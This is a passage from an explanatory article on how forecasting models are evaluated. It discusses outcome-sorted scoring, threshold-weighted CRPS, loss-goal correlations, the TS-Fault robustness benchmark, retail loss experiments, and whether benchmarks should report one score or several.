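| Honest | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 0.90 |

The alarmist gets a perfect score on the drops without any information about them. Likewise, higher coverage in transitions does not by itself show that the lookup table or the mixed samples are better forecasts, because a range that is always wide will also contain more breakdowns.

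A safer design groups the test windows by what was known when the forecast was made. For traffic, this could be the current speed, the time of day or how often breakdowns followed similar past readings. Wang and colleagues already calculate probabilities of this last kind from the training data to decide how many samples to replace. Grouping the test windows by these probabilities would give a much clearer test, because a perfect 90% range has 90% coverage in every such group, including the one where a breakdown is most likely. If a model's coverage in that group is still 55%, its forecasts are wrong.

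For probability forecasts, another option is to score every window but concentrate on the values that matter. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this:

$$\int w(z)\,\big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}(y\le z)\big]^2\,dz$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that output will be at or below z, and the second term is 1 if output was at or below z and 0 otherwise. Setting w to 1 for low output and 0 elsewhere makes the score depend only on how well the forecast predicts low output. Because the weight depends on z and not on the outcome y, quiet windows still count toward the score, and a forecast that gives low output too high a probability is penalized in each of them.

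Sorting by outcome is still useful for seeing what a miss looks like. An evaluation that does this should also report the results for quiet windows and the number of false alarms, and it should not use the sorted results to choose the best model.

### Check whether a lower loss goes with a better result

A developer who has trained many models, or saved one model at many points in training, can next calculate the loss and a measure of the goal for each and correlate the two. Lambert and colleagues did this for control tasks and found weak correlations between likelihood and reward. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme values can't dominate it.

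*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure affects the answer. It tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets, first with clean input and then with four kinds of simulated fault at five levels of severity: a spike shifted in time, a broken relationship between variables, a false regime change combined with missing readings, and a sensor fault that spreads to other variables. The models had to predict the same clean future each time. With the spike and the broken relationship, the models ranked almost as they did on clean data, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.95. With the other two faults, the rankings were almost unrelated to those on clean data, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.06.

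Zhao and colleagues' main result is stronger, a correlation of −0.54 between accuracy on clean data and robustness to faults, which suggests that more accurate models are more fragile. But they measure robustness as the percentage increase in error, so a model with a small error on clean data looks fragile after a modest increase. By that measure, a model that ignored its input would be perfectly robust. Ranking the 21 models by their average MSE under faults instead gives a correlation with clean accuracy of about 0.05. Clean accuracy therefore barely predicts which models do best or worst under these faults.

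Their claim that foundation models are the most accurate on clean data but the most fragile also needs qualifying. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai did have the highest average errors under faults, but they ranked second, 11th and 13th on clean MSE.

None of this tests whether a model can forecast a real change. *TS-Fault* inserts a false regime change into the input but leaves the outcome unchanged, so a model that quickly recognises new regimes and continues them scores badly. A grid operator wants a model to respond to a real drop and ignore a broken sensor, and these two abilities need separate tests.

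Correlations across models can mislead in other ways. Including several very poor models usually produces a high correlation, but the developer has to choose among the good ones. Almost every measure improves early in training, so later checkpoints are more informative. Small samples are also unreliable. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

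### Retrain with only the loss changed

Only an experiment can show that the loss causes the problem. The developer trains the same network on the same data with two losses, tunes each with equal effort, and repeats the training from several random starting weights to see how much the results vary by chance. If the new loss improves the timing of changes but raises the MSE, accurate timing and low MSE probably conflict. If it improves both, the original training had not found the forecast with the lowest MSE. If neither improves, the input may not contain enough information, although one failed alternative doesn't prove it.

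The JD.com study of 13 losses includes such an experiment, on 31,213 retail series of 89 days each. Nie and colleagues used six of the losses to train two models: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural network. The table shows how far, on average, the forecasts were above or below actual sales. The groups of series overlap, because a series can have both many days without sales and highly variable sales.

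| Kind of series | XGBoost, MSE | XGBoost, MAE | TFT, MSE | TFT, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +4% | −9% | 0% | −8% |
| Ordinary | +2% | −3% | +2% | +2% |
| Many days without sales | +12% | −39% | −8% | −53% |
| Highly variable sales | +26% | −69% | −33% | −89% |

Nie and colleagues emphasise that XGBoost errs in opposite directions under the two losses, but the neural network forecasts too little for irregular items under both. The loss clearly matters, because it was the only thing changed within each model, but it doesn't determine the direction of the error on its own.

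A retailer relying on the overall error figures would draw the wrong conclusion. XGBoost trained on MAE had the lowest total absolute error relative to sales, 42.7% compared with 46.8% for the version trained on MSE, but it underestimated highly variable items by 69%. A similar bias across groups doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Forecasts from a simple rule based on recent sales were 3% to 6% too high in every group, but had the largest total error, 51.8%.

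Another experiment helps distinguish bias caused by the loss's target from bias caused by poor training. A perfect forecast of the mean has no average bias in any group that the model can identify from its input, so XGBoost's 26% overestimate can't come from targeting the mean. Nie and colleagues suspected that fitting all kinds of series with one model forces a compromise, so they trained a separate model for each kind. With MSE, this reduced the unevenness of the bias across groups by 83%. With MAE, it increased the unevenness by 33%, because each model could get closer to the median of its own group, which for irregular items is far below the mean.

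Grouping series by their past sales alone avoids the forecaster's dilemma. If the developer also uses sales from the test period to decide which series are irregular, the groups depend partly on the outcome, and the dilemma applies again.

### One score or several

Developers can run these tests on their own models, but most published comparisons are still based on MSE and MAE. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto want benchmark reports to cover three things: how close forecasts are to the real values, whether they preserve features such as trends and regime changes, and whether they help with decisions. They also want reports to show how errors vary between windows. In their example, DLinear's best, typical and worst forecasts of an electrical transformer's oil temperature look very different, although a single average error covers them all. Wang and colleagues similarly argue for reporting results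 by traffic regime, and Zhao and colleagues for reporting them by fault type and severity.

The main argument for a single score is that authors can't choose it after seeing their results. Suppose five models are equally good and a benchmark has ten independent measures. Each model has an 89% chance of coming first on at least one, so almost every author could claim a win. Real measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but choosing the threshold, tolerance and neighbourhood size gives authors many more ways to claim a win. A single score also lets researchers compare models that different groups tested years apart, and it takes much less work to calculate. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto partly accept this argument, since they want the additional measures to supplement averages rather than replace them.

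Fixing the measures in advance guards against selective reporting. Ebrahim and colleagues wrote down their methods, measures and five predictions before making any forecasts, and none of the predictions held without qualification. But their plan did not include the 48-step horizon or the forecast of zero sales, so they would have missed the two most revealing failures if they had followed it strictly. They reported both and labelled them as later additions, which lets readers treat them with more caution.

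Publishing the forecasts would reduce the conflict further. The organisers of M4, a forecasting competition whose results appeared in 2020, released the entrants' forecasts, so Ebrahim and colleagues could download them in 2026 and compare them with newer models. A benchmark could keep MSE as its headline number and also require every entrant to release the forecast for each window. Anyone who runs a control room could then apply their own thresholds and costs without persuading researchers to adopt them.
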